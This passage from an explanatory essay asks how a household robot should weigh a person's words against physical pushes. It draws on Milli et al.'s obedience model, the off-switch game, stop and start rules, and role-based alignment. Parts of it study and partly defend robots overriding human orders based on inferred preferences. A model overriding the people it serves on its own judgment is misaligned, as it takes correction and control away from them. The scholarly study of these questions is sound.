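Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) examined a closely related choice in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. In their model, a person who knows their own feature weights gives an order at every step but sometimes makes mistakes. One robot carries out every order. The other uses the orders to estimate the weights and then does what seems best. Milli and colleagues proved that the second robot does at least as well on average as the obedient one if its model of the person is correct and it acts on its average estimate of the weights. It does strictly better unless the two robots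 always behave identically, which happens only if the person never makes a mistake.

In the coffee example, a careful person with β = 1 orders the long route on 73% of trips and mistakenly orders the short one on the other 27%. The obedient robot earns an average of 1.73 per trip. A robot that has inferred the person's weights always takes the long route and earns 2 per trip, 0.27 more.

Now suppose the person makes no mistakes. On 27% of trips, a child's wet painting lies on the long route, and the robot has no feature for paintings. Taking the long route would ruin the painting, so it is worth 0, while the short route is still worth 1. The person correctly orders the short route on those trips. The robot receives the same mix of orders as before and overrides the same 27%, but this now loses an average of 0.27 per trip. The robot can't tell from the orders whether it is correcting mistakes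 or ruining paintings.

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features. A robot with missing features obeyed too rarely and could do worse than one that always obeyed, while a robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more often than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. So they recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few.

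They also recommend estimating the weights by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the person's orders most probable and ignoring any prior beliefs. A robot that does this follows a person's first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best one. If the robot misjudges how error-prone the person is, the best action stays the same, because the mistake multiplies all the estimated weights by the same number.

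This suggests a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks each order separately to see whether any set of weights could explain it. If it often finds none, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped a robot with missing features and didn't hurt one with the right features. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but err on the side of obedience for now.

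The person in their model gives only one order at a time, though. When someone says one thing and pushes for another, a rule of obedience doesn't determine which signal the robot should follow. The model's obedient robot carries out the current order, so the closest equivalent is to follow the latest signal. The simulations also involved no real people. They show that inference can be worse than obedience, but not how often a household robot would be missing an important feature.

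### The safer option

The fifth rule gives more weight to the harm each mistake would cause than to which signal is more likely to be right. Suppose the robot is 80% sure that the push across the laptop reflects what the owner wants. Assume that crossing will ruin the laptop if the owner does want it protected, and that a ruined laptop is a loss of 50 and a needless detour a loss of 1. Crossing then has an expected loss of 0.2 × 50 = 10, while going round has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The robot should cross only if it is more than 98% sure.

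Krasheninnikov and colleagues' kitchen robot follows a similar principle when it makes dough and then stops. The principle works best when one option has little downside and keeps the others open. If the owner wanted speed, they can push again, but another push can't undo a spill on a keyboard.

Choosing the "safer" option requires a measure of harm, which is part of what the person and the robot disagree about. The owner might be using a broken laptop as a coaster. A robot that always picked the safer option would also refuse the biscuits every time, whatever the person had decided. Sometimes no option is safe. For example, a robot arm holding a pan of hot oil above someone's hand can't treat staying still as harmless.

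In the off-switch game, the payoff from stopping affects whether the robot should wait for the person's decision. If stopping has a payoff of −3 instead of 0, waiting yields 0.5 − 5e. Switching off immediately yields −3 and acting immediately yields −1, so waiting is best only if e is below 30%, compared with 40% before.

### Stopping, starting and the person's own body

When stopping does little harm, a robot should need less evidence to stop than to start. Suppose each channel, speech or physical action, wrongly signals "start" 5% of the time and misses a genuine "stop" 5% of the time, independently of the other.

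| Rule | Unwanted starts | Missed stops |
|---|---|---|
| Either channel is enough | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Both channels must agree | 0.25% | 9.75% |

The robot should stop if the person signals it to by either word or action, and start a risky movement only if the person signals it to by both. Factories use the same principle. DGUV, the German association of accident insurers, explains that an enabling switch lets a robot move only while a worker holds the switch down. Pressing the switch must not start a movement by itself, so the worker also has to give a separate start command.

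A push across the laptop both stops the old movement and begins a new one. The robot can accept the stop without helping with the new movement by letting its arm go slack. The person can then move the cup across the keyboard by hand, which lets them get around a hidden obstacle immediately. A clumsy push can still move the cup over the keyboard, but the robot won't continue in that direction after the person lets go.

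The case for stopping is strongest when the robot is touching the person's body. Suppose someone asks a feeding robot for lunch and then pushes the spoon away from their mouth. They may be full, or the soup may be too hot. They have the best information about both, and they are entitled to refuse even if they are mistaken, so the earlier request shouldn't count against the push at all.

Some people have tremors or spasms that push a feeding robot's spoon away even when they want to eat. The robot should still withdraw the spoon, because a short delay does little harm, but it shouldn't conclude that they dislike the food. It can offer the spoon again and let them use another signal, such as a word or a nod.

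A robot should be more cautious when someone pulls it towards their own body. If someone being shaved pulls the razor towards their throat, the robot shouldn't treat the pull as permission to press harder. The person still has authority over their own body, but an accidental pull could be fatal, so the robot needs much clearer evidence that they meant it.

### When the pusher isn't the speaker

If the words and the push come from different people, those people may simply disagree, leaving no contradiction for the robot to explain. The robot therefore first has to work out who pushed. Suppose it starts at even odds on whether its owner is careful or hurried, and a visitor would push the cup across the laptop half the time whatever the owner wanted. If the owner certainly pushed, the probability that the owner is careful falls to 27%. If there is only a 20% chance that the owner pushed, it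 falls to 45%. If someone else certainly pushed, it stays at 50%.

Whether a person may control the robot also depends on who they are. Milli and colleagues argue that a self-driving car should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident. Ranking people wouldn't be enough, though. If the owner says "take the shortest way" and a guest pushes the cup away from the guest's own laptop, the guest has a good claim to be followed.

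One solution is to give people different powers over the robot:

| Person | Stop it | Steer it now | Change what it does next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone in the room | Yes | No | No |
| Someone whose body or property is at risk | Yes | Yes, away from the danger | Only where their body or property is concerned |
| The owner | Yes | Yes, unless it endangers someone else | Yes, within the same limit |

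Letting anyone stop the robot makes sense for a kitchen arm, but not for the toddler's car. The table also needs exceptions for places where ownership matters less. In a care home, the institution may own the robot and a nurse may instruct it, but the resident should still be able to push the spoon away.

### Social roles instead of preferences

These powers come from ideas about ownership, hospitality and care, not from estimates of anyone's feature weights. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that such norms should be the main target of alignment. People's preferences change over time and depend on the context and on each other, so it is hard to see how they could give an AI system a coherent goal. The paper proposes aligning a system with the standards for its role instead. For a general-purpose assistant, this means the ideal of a good assistant, not one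 user's preferences or the whole of human morality.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already train language models to meet standards rather than satisfy preferences, though developers don't describe it that way. Developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers and call the results preferences. But these people are usually judging the answers against standards such as harmlessness, and might choose differently as users. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore reject the idea that the training recovers a "true reward function" in somebody's head.

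On this view, the right response to a conflict between words and touch depends on the robot's job. A good waiter hands over the cup when a customer reaches for it, even if the customer asked a minute ago for it to go somewhere else. A good carer stops when a patient pushes the spoon away. But when a learner steers towards a cyclist, a good driving instructor brakes rather than giving way, however firmly the learner is holding the wheel.

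One objection is that the role may settle who has authority but leave the robot unsure what that person wants. A good waiter respects the customer's wishes about the laptop, but still has to infer whether the customer has changed their mind. Household robots also have no established role. The same arm might serve coffee, help someone out of a chair and keep a child away from the stove, and the norms for these jobs conflict. And norms can be bad. For centuries, servants were expected never to question an order, and a manufacturer that defined a household robot's role might put its own interests first.

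Defenders of the role-based view can answer that inferring preferences also depends on norms, because it relies on the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. Someone also has to decide whether a guest's push counts, and data about the owner's weights can't settle that.

The two approaches are more compatible than this dispute suggests. Norms are better suited to deciding who may stop the robot, whose property it must protect and which pushes it must never resist. Within those limits, the robot still has to estimate whether this owner, this morning, minds coffee passing over a closed laptop, because no ideal of a good waiter includes that information.
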